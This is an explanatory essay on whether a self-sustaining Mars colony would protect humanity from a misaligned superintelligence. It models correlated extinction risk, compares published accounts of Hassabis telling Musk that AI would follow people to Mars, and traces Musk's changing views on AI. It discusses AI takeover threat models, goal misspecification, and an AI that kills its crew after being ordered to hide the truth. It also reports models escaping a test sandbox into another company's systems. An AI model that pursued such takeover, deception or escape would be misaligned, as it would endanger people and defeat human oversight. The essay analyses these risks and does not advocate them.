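# Could a Mars colony escape a misaligned superintelligence?

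## Mars as insurance against extinction, and why AI is a special case

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, wants to build a city on Mars that could survive without Earth, mainly as insurance. If something destroys civilization on one planet, people on the other carry on. In an interview with the American magazine *Tablet*, which the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ covered in *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), he listed uncontrolled AI alongside natural disasters and world war as a danger to humanity. It is fairly clear how a city on Mars would help against an asteroid, but much less clear how it would help against a hostile machine cleverer than any person. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind reportedly told Musk around 2012 that such a machine would simply follow people there.

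### The insurance argument

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Musk described two paths: people stay on Earth until some extinction event, or they settle a second planet. He had no particular event or date in mind. He chose Mars largely by elimination, since Venus is too hot, Mercury is too close to the Sun, the moons of Jupiter and Saturn are too far away, and Earth's Moon is small, airless and poorer in resources. He wanted a self-sustaining city there, one that would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming for good. He thought this would take about a million people, or 10,000 flights at 100 passengers a ship. Because the planets line up for an economical trip only about every 26 months (the launch window), he expected this to take 40 to 100 years from the first ship.

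SpaceX makes the corporate version of the argument in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. It describes life on one planet as a "single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine, and proposes "species-level redundancy" as the remedy. The passage lists asteroid impacts, volcanoes, changes in the Sun and global wars as threats, but not AI, which the prospectus describes shortly afterwards as the best tool for settling other worlds. The board has also tied a grant of one billion shares for Musk to the goal. The grant vests only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*.

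The threats Musk lists vary with the occasion. In a 2025 Deccan Herald profile, he calls Mars "life insurance of life collectively" and describes a race to make it self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow demographic decline. In December 2026 he added a new dark age in which people lose the knowledge behind modern technology, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026), and proposed storing copies of that knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. The outlet remarked that his example, Western Europe after Rome, simplifies the history. All these concerns rest on his belief that conscious life may exist only on Earth, so its extinction here could end it everywhere. He argued this at Davos in January 2026, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*.

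SpaceX writes in the prospectus that reliance on one planet carries a risk "with a probability of one". This is true only in the sense that any constant risk, however small, becomes a near-certainty given enough time. If natural hazards had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity each century, humanity would have even odds of lasting about 69 million years, roughly the time since the dinosaurs died out. At that rate, nobody would need to hurry to Mars because of asteroids. The case for hurrying comes almost entirely from dangers that people create, including AI.

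*The Economist* called Musk's fear of extinction misplaced and argued that making Earth expendable is a poor reason to settle other planets. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, questioned whether the magazine's own reasoning was misguided. A more practical objection is that Earth after almost any disaster would still be a better place to live than Mars, since it would have breathable air and liquid water. That is a fair point about where to live, but it doesn't quite answer the insurance argument, which depends on whether anyone survives to return to Earth.

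### Refuges, and risks that reach both planets

A refuge is a place set apart so that some people survive a disaster that kills or ruins the rest. A deep bunker with ten years of food is a refuge, and a Mars city would be a much larger and more distant one. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper on detecting alien civilizations, describes a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars as a "lifeboat" that could repopulate Earth after the effects of a disaster had passed. According to the paper, even one such colony would protect the species against climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and war within a single planet.

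*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that Mars protects humanity against a one-planet disaster once it supports a large population with no reliance on Earth, and that merely putting colonies there is not enough. If an asteroid destroyed civilization on Earth, a base that imported its medicines and spare parts would also die out once its supplies were gone.

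The disasters in question are existential risks, which *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) defines as risks that "threaten the survival or development of humanity". An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify. So would a permanent worldwide tyranny, because humanity would survive but lose its future potential for good. The Black Death would not qualify because humanity recovered, although it may have killed a third of Europe and a tenth of the people then living.

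How much a refuge helps against an existential risk depends on how likely the same disaster is to destroy the refuge too. If *p* is the chance that a disaster destroys civilization on Earth over some period, and *c* is the chance that such a disaster also destroys the colony, then having a colony reduces the chance of losing everything from *p* to *p* × *c*, ignoring the chance that the colony fails for other reasons. For an asteroid and a fully self-sustaining city, *c* is close to zero, so the colony removes nearly all of the danger. The colony removes almost none of it when *c* is close to one, as with a correlated risk, which is likely to destroy other settlements if it destroys one.

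The textbook example of a disaster that would reach every planet in the solar system is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and wreck all matter in its path. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord classes war, disease and tyranny as somewhat correlated between planets. He puts vacuum collapse and AI that does not share human aims in a separate category, as "almost completely correlated".

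In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall (2024) quotes Ord's judgement but questions the part about AI. He allows that information, including a misaligned AI, could travel between worlds at the speed of light, so a settlement safe from physical attack might still be in danger. But he doubts that AI belongs in the same category as vacuum collapse, because something on the other planet would have to receive the program and run it.

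In a 2025 interview that the Deccan Herald recounts, Musk put the chance of robots annihilating humanity at 20 percent. Suppose for illustration that this is right, that all other extinction risks together come to 1 percent, and that *c*, the chance that a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth also kills the colony, is 0.1 for those other risks. If *c* for AI is 0.95, a Mars city lowers the total risk from 21 percent to about 19, a small benefit for 10,000 flights. If *c* for AI is 0.5, the total falls to about 10 percent, and the city looks like one of the best investments anyone could make. These figures are crude, and the 20 percent was an offhand answer, but if they are roughly right, the value of Mars as insurance depends mostly on whether a colony would survive a catastrophe caused by AI.

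### Superintelligence, and weaker AI dangers

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain, including science, engineering and strategy. It could design rockets better than the best engineers, plan better than the best generals and argue better than the best lawyers. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

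An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity want, even if it hates no one. In a February 2025 post quoted by the Deccan Herald, Musk gave the example of an AI trained to treat misgendering as one of the worst harms, which might conclude that killing all humans is the only certain way to prevent it. The example reflects his politics, but it follows the standard pattern in discussions of AI risk. The makers specify something they care about but leave out things they care about more, and the system satisfies the specification in a way they would never have accepted. The goal in Musk's example would also extend to Mars, since people there could misgender each other too.

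In many AI disasters, no machine would be steering events towards a goal once the disaster was under way. People might use an AI system as a tool to design a lethal virus or shut down power grids. A limited system might also fail. For example, software that watches for missile launches could misread a sensor and lead two governments to start a nuclear war. In these cases, *c* has the same value as it would for a plague or war with some other cause. The hard case for Mars is a misaligned superintelligence that is still running after Earth has fallen.

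### Hazards that do not look for survivors

Distance protects a Mars colony from an asteroid that hits Earth, because the damage has a limited range and Mars is outside it. The same is true of a supervolcano. An asteroid's path also doesn't depend on where people live, so building a city on Mars has no effect on where the next one lands. Because hazards like these have no goals, physics alone determines *c*, and an engineer can estimate it without considering anyone's intentions.

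An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about a goal, whether a person, an army or an AI. Unlike a threat that has no goals, an agent can find out where the survivors are, choose a method that suits their situation, and try another if the first fails. It can also wait, and an agent in no hurry would find the 26-month gap between launch windows only a small obstacle.

A virus that kills everyone it infects would be much less dangerous to a self-sustaining Mars colony if it leaked from a laboratory by accident than if a group made it to kill everybody. After an accidental leak, the colony would be well protected, because the trip takes months. Infected passengers would probably fall ill long before landing, and the colony could refuse the ship. A group trying to kill everybody would know about the colony, and could hide a sample in cargo, time an infection, or recruit a colonist.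 The biology and the distance are the same in both cases, but *c* is much higher when the attack is deliberate.

The redundancy SpaceX promises protects well against failures that are independent of each other, but an adversary can make them dependent by targeting both planets. Computer backups have the same weakness. A copy of a company's files in another building is a very good defence against fire but a poor one against an intruder who wants the files gone, because a competent intruder looks for the backups first.

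War falls somewhere between the two. Nuclear missiles that two countries aim at each other's cities will not hit Mars, so Musk's argument holds for the war he usually describes. But people at war choose their targets, and they might attack the colony if it took sides or they thought it had. The 2014 paper's claim therefore needs its restriction to war *within* one planet.

Agency could also help a colony survive. Unlike a blind hazard, an agent can decide to spare survivors, either because its goals favour them or because chasing them isn't worth the trouble. So for a misaligned superintelligence, *c* could be close to one or quite low, depending on whether the AI would have a reason to go after a colony, whether it could get there or reach the colony's machines by radio, and what the colonists could do about it. Calculations about orbits and radiation can't settle the value of *c*.

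### What would count as escape

"Escape" could mean any of several outcomes, and people who disagree about Mars and AI may have different ones in mind. To see the differences, suppose a misaligned superintelligence takes over Earth and everyone there dies. A city of a million people on Mars watches it happen 3 to 22 minutes late, because radio signals take that long to travel between the planets.

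The easiest form of escape is for the colonists to outlast Earth by some years, and distance directly helps with this. They have stores and workshops, the next launch window may be two years away, and the AI may be busy. The colony then ends when a part fails that nobody on Mars can make, or when something hostile arrives from Earth. The extra years are worth something to the people who get them, but they don't achieve Musk's aim, because humanity still goes extinct.

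A better outcome is that the colony survives indefinitely because the AI leaves it alone. The colony would have to manage without Earth, and the AI would have to stay indifferent for as long as the colony exists, including after it has used up whatever it wanted closer to Earth. Even then, a million people would be stuck on one cold planet because a superintelligence controlled everything else in the solar system, and humanity might well have lost most of its future for good. By Thorstad's definition, that could still be an existential catastrophe, though clearly a better one than everybody dying.

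The most demanding grade is survival under attack, where the AI tries to destroy the colony and fails. The colonists would need defences that could detect and stop whatever it sent, whether spacecraft or software, and that kept working against an opponent by definition far better than they are at science, engineering and strategy. Distance would give them warning time at most. A million people would have to build these defences with the industry of a single young city.

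## What Hassabis told Musk, and how the accounts differ

Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012, two years after Hassabis co-founded DeepMind. Soon afterwards, Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory, where they talked about what each was building. Hassabis brought up superintelligent machines, and Musk went quiet. The published accounts mostly agree on these events, but they differ on whether Hassabis only added AI to the list of dangers that a Mars colony might protect against, or told Musk that a colony would be no protection from it.

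### The published versions

Walter Isaacson describes the setting most fully in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), which TIME adapted from his biography of Musk and published on 6 September 2023. In his account, Musk and Hassabis were in the SpaceX canteen, overlooking the assembly lines. Musk explained that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

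In that article, Hassabis doesn't say that the machines would go to Mars. This matters a lot to the argument, because if AI is one more threat alongside asteroids and world war, Musk has another reason to build his city.

On 3 December 2023, The New York Times published a version with the opposite implication in a history of OpenAI, the AI company that Musk later helped to found. In this version, whose key phrases Gizmodo quoted, Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonize Mars to escape "overpopulation and other dangers on Earth". Hassabis agreed that this could work, provided that superintelligent machines did not "follow and destroy humanity on Mars, too". The idea was new to Musk and left him speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind alongside the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Business Insider's report on the same story, *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind* (2023), places the conversation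 just after a tour of SpaceX headquarters and gives Musk's motive as wanting to learn more about the technology.

Thiel told the story in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He had backed DeepMind from early on and had known Musk since the 1990s, but he offered only what he called "the rough conversation". In it, each man says he is working on the most important project in the world, Hassabis on building a superhuman AI and Musk on making humanity interplanetary. Hassabis then says, "you know my AI will be able to follow you to Mars" (quoted in UnHerd, 2025), and Musk goes quiet. Thiel added that Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point, which Thiel linked to Musk's loss of faith in Mars as a political project.

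Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in March 2026, gave the most recent version at a launch event. The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his telling, Musk again says his project is the most important, because people can go to Mars if anything goes wrong with Earth. Hassabis answers that if his AI wants to follow, "it'll just build its own rocket and follow you". After a long silence, Musk says he thinks he wants to do AI too, and he tries to buy DeepMind.

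Maureen Dowd's profile of Musk in *Vanity Fair* is older than any of these. Newser's summary of it, *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (31 March 2017), quotes Dowd as writing that Musk wants a settlement off Earth partly as a "bolt-hole" in case "AI goes rogue and turns on humanity". It also reports that he held a stake in DeepMind to keep a "wary eye" on AI, not to make a fortune. Dowd therefore counts AI among Musk's reasons for going to Mars, whereas in Isaacson's account Musk has to hear about the danger from Hassabis.

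The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk* prints the bolt-hole line as a direct quotation from Musk, but Newser's attribution to Dowd is more plausible. The quotation starts "One reason we needed to colonize Mars", and the past tense fits a writer's paraphrase better than Musk describing his current plans.

The table compares the five versions. A dash means that the summary or telling doesn't cover the point.

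| Version | Who brought up AI? | Did Musk see Mars as a shelter from AI? | Did Hassabis say AI would follow? | How did Musk react? | What did he do next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowd, 2017, as summarized by Newser | – | Yes, as a "bolt-hole" | – | – | Held a stake in DeepMind to keep watch on AI |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Hassabis | No; he named war, asteroids and collapse | – | Silent for almost a minute | Invested $5 million |
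| New York Times, December 2023, as quoted by Gizmodo | Hassabis | No; he named overpopulation and "other dangers" | Yes, as the condition on which the plan would fail | Speechless | Invested alongside Thiel |
| Thiel, June 2025, as quoted by UnHerd | Hassabis | – | Yes, it would be "able to" | Went quiet | Took until 2024 to absorb the point |
| Mallaby, 2026, at the Council on Foreign Relations | Hassabis | Not specifically; Mars was for "anything" that went wrong | Yes, if it wanted to, in its own rocket | A long silence | Tried to buy DeepMind |

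### How much the agreement is worth

Musk falls silent in all four versions that describe his reaction, and Hassabis brings up AI in all four. These versions are probably not independent, which would weaken the corroboration. Only Musk and Hassabis appear in the scene. Isaacson quotes Hassabis by name on the visit ("Elon and I hit it off right away"), and Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. So at least two of the four versions probably rely on Hassabis's memory, and Thiel could have heard the story from either man.

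Isaacson also interviewed Musk at length and reports what Musk concluded during the silence, which only Musk could know. I take that as modest evidence that Musk accepts the outline of the story, though not that he accepts any particular wording.

Some details appear in only one account. Only Isaacson gives the length of the silence and the sum of $5 million. Only Mallaby mentions the AI building a rocket or says that Musk announced on the spot that he wanted to do AI too. Mallaby was entertaining an audience, and the rocket may be his embellishment or one that Hassabis added over years of retelling. Thiel and Mallaby both include the contest over whose project matters most, but Isaacson does not.

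Dowd's version is easier to reconcile with the New York Times version than with Isaacson's. In the Times version, Musk is speechless at the idea that machines would follow people to Mars. He could already have feared AI and thought of Mars as a refuge from it without considering that. In Isaacson's version, the danger itself seems new to him.

### The stake in DeepMind and the failed bid

Mallaby goes straight from the silence to the attempt to buy the company, which came more than a year later. According to Isaacson, Musk described DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page a few weeks after the canteen conversation. Page dismissed Musk's worries about AI, and at Musk's birthday party in 2013 the two argued over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. At the end of that year, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise money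 to stop the deal, and during a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in a closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI.

The bid failed, and Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Mallaby attributes this to Musk's lack of serious computing power at the time, which Hassabis pointed out to him. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, also gives Google's credible promise of computing power as the main reason for the outcome. The reviewer adds that it seemed doubtful Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's support, and that other sources conflict on which buyer would have left DeepMind more independent.

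The reviewer also suggests that Musk's boasting to Page about his investment may have helped bring about the sale Musk tried to prevent. Musk had bought the stake to keep an eye on a dangerous technology, and Page was the person he least trusted with it.

The accounts differ on why Musk wanted DeepMind. Isaacson and Dowd say he wanted to keep watch on a danger. Mallaby attributes the bid to a "will to win" and an ambition to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Both could be true. But if Musk took Hassabis's point seriously, buying into DeepMind was a sensible response, because someone who can't escape a misaligned superintelligence has to influence how people build it. Musk kept trying to do that after Google bought DeepMind. Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk thought it worthless. In 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI with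 Sam Altman as a counterweight to Google.

### What the two men have said on the record

Musk made the same point in public less than three years after the meeting, when Isaacson interviewed him on stage at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco in October 2014. Musk described a self-improving machine with a harmful goal, such as a spam filter that decides to get rid of spam by getting rid of people. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported that Musk did not think Mars would be a good escape route, because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* quotes him as saying it was "more likely than not" that in some apocalypse scenario "it may follow people from Earth".

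Geier doesn't mention Hassabis, so the remark doesn't prove that Musk got the idea from him. But it shows that Musk held the view by 2014, which is hard to reconcile with Thiel's claim that Musk needed until 2024 to take it in. Thiel could answer that saying something on a stage is different from acting on it, and Musk did carry on with Mars. The Daily Caller item reports that Musk told *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that robots might *not* follow people to Mars. That would be a reversal, but I put little weight on it because the item gives no quotation for it and earlier attributes Dowd's words to Musk.

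Musk testified about Page in Oakland on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased towards his own species. Isaacson had told the same story three years earlier. The testimony supports the account of the quarrel with Page, but it isn't evidence of what Hassabis said in the canteen.

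The emails and texts that the lawsuit made public show that Musk and his associates were deeply worried about Hassabis. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes him as a huge theme of the documents and quotes a warning of "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed him down. They would have had less reason to write this if they had thought they could escape his AI by moving to Mars.

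Isaacson reports Hassabis's account of the visit to the factory. The remark about AI following people to Mars is worded differently in the New York Times, Thiel's interview and Mallaby's talk, so none of the three can safely be treated as a verbatim quotation. Business Insider asked representatives of Musk and DeepMind about the New York Times version in December 2023, outside business hours, and received no immediate reply.

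### The remark as an argument

Whatever the exact words were, the argument behind them stands or falls on its own. It needs three premises about a misaligned superintelligence that has already taken over Earth:

- **Motive:** the AI would have a reason to reach the colony.
- **Ability:** it would be able to get there, either by sending machines or by sending software to computers that the colonists already use.
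- **No defence:** the colony could not keep itself out of reach, whether by hiding, cutting its radio links or destroying whatever arrived.

The conclusion is that Mars is no refuge from such an AI. This does not strictly follow from the AI's ability to reach a colony, because it might land, take some minerals and leave the people alone. The AI must also want the colonists gone or want things they need to live.

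None of the reported wordings covers all of this. In Thiel's version, Hassabis claims only that the AI "will be able to" follow. In Mallaby's, he says it could follow if it wanted to, but leaves open whether it would want to. The New York Times wording is also conditional, since in it the plan works as long as the machines don't follow. In all three, Hassabis identifies a way Musk's plan could fail without showing that an AI would have any reason to follow the colonists. That is reasonable for a remark over lunch, but someone could accept everything he reportedly said and still think the colony would probably survive because the AI wouldn't choose to follow.

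The premises also give a rough way to estimate *c*, the chance that the colony dies along with Earth. Let *m* be the probability that the AI has a motive of the harmful kind, *a* the probability that it is able to reach Mars if it has the motive, and *d* the probability that the colony's defences fail if it has both. Then

*c* = *m* × *a* × *d*.

Multiplying the probabilities weakens the argument more than one might expect. Someone who is 90 percent confident of each premise gets a *c* of only about 0.73. With the illustrative figures used earlier (a 20 percent risk from AI and 1 percent from everything else), the city would then cut the total risk from 21 percent to about 15 percent, a substantial benefit. The city does little good when *c* is 0.95, but a *c* that high requires about 98 percent confidence in each premise.

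Musk's estimate in 2014 was much lower than that. "More likely than not" means *c* is above one half, and if it were only just above, a Mars city would remove nearly half of the total risk. He could therefore call Mars a poor escape from AI and keep building rockets to get there without contradicting himself.

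## What Musk has said since about AI and Mars

Since 2014, Musk has continued to call AI a threat to human survival and to build rockets, but his view of what to do about AI has changed much more. Until 2018 he asked governments to regulate it or slow it down. By 2026 he ran an AI company, thought nobody could stop the technology, and suspected that nobody should. He used to see Mars as his way of keeping humanity alive, and now treats it as one of several ways, including AI. He has been least consistent about whether distance would protect colonists from a hostile AI. He doubted that it would in 2014, seems to have had some hope that it would in 2023, and defended the idea in posts on 25 July 2026.

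### The warnings of 2014 to 2018

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly likely. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat people faced and suggested national or international oversight. He compared AI developers to a man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Afifi-Sabet's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (2026) takes its title from the best-known line of that talk.

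That same month, he told the *Vanity Fair* conference that an AI apocalypse might well follow people off Earth, so he needed a plan for AI other than Mars.

His warnings in 2017 and 2018 fit this. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI endangered all of civilization, whereas car crashes and faulty drugs harm only some people. He urged them to regulate AI before a disaster, because afterwards would be too late. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018 he called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But at the same event he used a third world war as his example of why people needed a base on Mars. He argued that a base that far away would probably survive the war and could help shorten the dark age after it.

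In September 2018, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and that nobody had listened. Two months later he told the news site Axios that humans would have to merge with machines to overcome the threat, according to Crosswalk's *Does God Believe in Elon Musk?* (2018).

### OpenAI and Neuralink

In May 2015, before he founded any AI company, Musk met one-on-one with President Obama, explained the risk from AI and proposed regulation. He told Isaacson that Obama "got it" but was never going to act on it.

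OpenAI was founded later that year. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, Musk and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems in the hands of large companies would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because competing systems would keep each other in check, and this was Musk's reason for letting anyone build on OpenAI's code. But having more developers also means more chances for one of them to build something dangerous, and more pressure on all of them to hurry. Musk has since conceded part of this. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), CEOInterviews.AI's partial transcript of his interview with The Economist, he says that founding OpenAI, from which the rival company Anthropic later split off, ended up accelerating AI, which he hadn't intended.

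Musk had a different rationale for Neuralink, which makes chips to connect the brain to a computer. He reasoned that AI systems closely tied to people would act as extensions of a person's will and be less likely to develop goals of their own. His Axios remark about merging expresses the same idea, which is most plausible while the human and the machine have roughly similar ability. By December 2026 Musk expected digital intelligence to outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of his interview with *Tablet*. It is hard to see what a human brain would contribute to such a pairing, or how it could overrule the machine.

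Safety was not Musk's only motive. In Isaacson's account, he broke with OpenAI in 2018 because he wanted to develop AI at his own companies. He had asked to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and OpenAI's team refused.

### Spring 2023

In March 2023 Musk asked Isaacson to visit him in Austin to discuss a few things he would only talk about in person. Musk wondered aloud what anyone could do to make AI safe and to "assure that human consciousness survives". Isaacson describes him speculating about how long people had to build a lasting colony on Mars before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilization on Earth.

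That worry makes most sense if the colony has some chance of outliving the apocalypse, so it fits poorly with what Musk said in 2014. But the description is Isaacson's, and nothing he quotes Musk as saying that day amounts to a claim that Mars would be safe.

When Musk said that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", he was comparing it with Twitter, which he had bought the previous autumn, not with AI safety. With AI coming, he doubted that Twitter deserved so much of his time. After a pause he added that he also needed to make AI safe, which was why he was starting an AI company.

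The company, xAI, would take a new approach to safety by trying to build an AI that cared above all about truth. Musk argued that such an AI would want to understand the universe, and would therefore probably want to preserve humanity, since "we are an interesting part of the universe". This is a weak argument, because being interested in something doesn't necessarily lead to protecting it. Biologists are interested in fruit flies, for example, and breed them in bottles to study them. An AI that wanted to study people might not need eight billion of them, or care much how they lived.

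Musk has described OpenAI, Neuralink and xAI as attempts to make an AI catastrophe less likely. A Mars city can help only after one has happened. Someone who thought *c* for AI was close to one would put all his effort into the AI companies, and someone who thought it was close to zero could concentrate on rockets. Musk has done both for more than a decade, which suggests that he puts *c* somewhere in the middle or has never settled on a value.

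### Thiel's claim about 2024

In June 2025, Thiel claimed that Musk had lost faith in Mars in 2024, but only as a political project, a place where people could build a different kind of society. According to Thiel, Musk had concluded that the American government and "woke" AI would follow the settlers there.

The evidence for this is thin. Over dinner in 2024, Thiel said he wanted to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk replied that there was nowhere to go. About two hours later, at home, Thiel inferred that Musk must have given up on Mars. But Musk may have meant something more ordinary, since Mars had no settlement that someone unhappy with the election could have moved to.

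Most of what Musk has said since suggests the opposite. In a December 2025 podcast, he placed multi-planetary life in his "evolutionary hall of fame", according to The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he holds more than 80 percent of the voting shares in SpaceX and argues that he needs this control to ensure the company builds a Mars colony even if profits suffer for a while. The share grant that depends on a million people living on Mars also gives him a financial reason to build the colony.

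This doesn't quite refute Thiel, because Musk was talking about Mars as a second home for humanity and Thiel was talking about it as a way out of American politics. Musk could have given up on escaping politics and still wanted the second home. His conduct in 2024 gives Thiel some support, since putting a great deal of money and influence into Trump's campaign makes sense for someone who thinks he can't get away from Washington. Musk has since told The Economist that he "got carried away".

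The pursuit Thiel describes is much milder than the one Hassabis had in mind. A government could reach settlers through the launch licences and supplies a young colony depends on. A politically slanted AI could arrive as ordinary software the settlers brought with them. Musk could fear both without thinking that any AI would set out to destroy the colony.

### The Economist interview of July 2026

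Musk's longest recent statement on AI comes from a 90-minute interview at a Tesla factory in Texas with Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief. He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. He said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people, and that the gap between people and AI would be far wider. He still expected an "age of amazing abundance", barring something like a nuclear war. Novak (2026), in an unfriendly account titled *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, reports that Musk insisted money wouldn't matter by 2036 and recommended Iain Banks's novels as a picture of the future.

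Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once given a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. He had endorsed roughly that range in March 2024, when he said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the 20 percent he gave in 2025 is the top of it. He told Minton Beddoes only that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again whether he still held to 10 to 20 percent, he talked about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary above CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, Musk maintained his old estimate, but in the exchange he neither repeated nor withdrew it.

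The difference between 20 percent and "not zero" matters a lot to the case for Mars. In the earlier illustration, with *c* at 0.95 for AI and a 20 percent risk from AI, a Mars city removed less than a tenth of the total danger. If "not zero" means one chance in a thousand and the other figures stay the same, the city cuts the total from 1.1 percent to about 0.2 percent, a reduction of about four fifths. Musk's original argument for Mars therefore gets stronger as his estimate of the risk from AI falls. Nothing in the interview suggests that he had this in mind, and someone who expects humans to lose control within ten years would have trouble defending one in a thousand.

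She also asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. He answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." The comparison is slightly unfair, since people can refuse to board a rocket but not to live in a world with AI. Leaving Earth would come closest to refusing, if it worked, but Musk did not mention it.

His mood had changed more than his forecast. He had decided to "look on the bright side" because he couldn't see any way to stop AI, and he added that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". That goes well beyond what he told Rogan in 2018, when he thought the world should slow down but had failed to persuade it. The Economist remarked that the new outlook conveniently serves his interests, which is fair, given that xAI is now part of SpaceX. But he was already resigned to AI several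 years before xAI was founded, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. He also admitted that AI could still move him from "exhilaration to terror" within a day.

Musk did offer one practical measure, which built on Hassabis's proposal that the American government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. In Musk's version, leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, would have a week or two to examine each other's models before release. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the government would act only if a company failed to deal with a problem its rivals had flagged. Musk wanted this to start immediately. He recorded the interview on a Monday, and later that week OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into another company's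 systems. That Wednesday, Musk posted, "We are in the Singularity", a term for the point at which AI drives change too fast for people to predict or control.

Minton Beddoes suggested to Musk that Mars no longer seemed to be his overall ambition. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) paraphrases him as replying that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness and carry it into the far future, that Mars was just a vehicle for that, and that AI had now become a very important part of the goal.

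Musk's "always" is fairly accurate, since in Isaacson's account he gave much the same reason for his rockets in 2012, in a conversation in the SpaceX canteen. The part about AI is new. In that conversation AI was something that could ruin the plan, but by 2026 Musk could not imagine a plan without it. If every plan includes AI, it will also be on Mars, and the colonists will not escape it by moving there.

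### October 2026: bootloaders and chimpanzees

In early October 2026, Musk returned to the idea that humanity is a biological bootloader for machine intelligence. He had dreaded this idea in 2014, but now he suggested that humanity might count it as a success if it started a superintelligence that then spread beyond Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still voiced concern about the risks.

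This brings him close to the view of Larry Page, who told him in 2013 that machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light that nobody should let go out. He hasn't adopted Page's view, and when he retold the story of their quarrel in December, he still counted himself on the human team. But if a rocket programme carried superintelligence to other worlds and every human died, it would have failed completely as insurance for humanity, even though it would be a success by Page's standard.

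Isaacson interviewed him again later that month for a new podcast. Podnews' *Walter Isaacson’s New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (2026) lists Musk as a launch guest, and Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) gives an edited translation of the conversation. Musk said that the threat to human existence remained and that he had never denied it. But he said no individual could halt the global race, so he could either watch from outside or take part and perhaps push it in a better direction. He had similarly described the choice to The Economist as being sad about AI or joining the club.

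He also returned to truth-seeking as a safeguard, and warned against training an AI to treat two contradictory statements as true. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it resolves the conflict by killing them and delivering the bodies. The example is about honesty in training, but the story also takes place on a spacecraft, where distance from Earth doesn't protect the crew because the computer that attacks them runs the ship.

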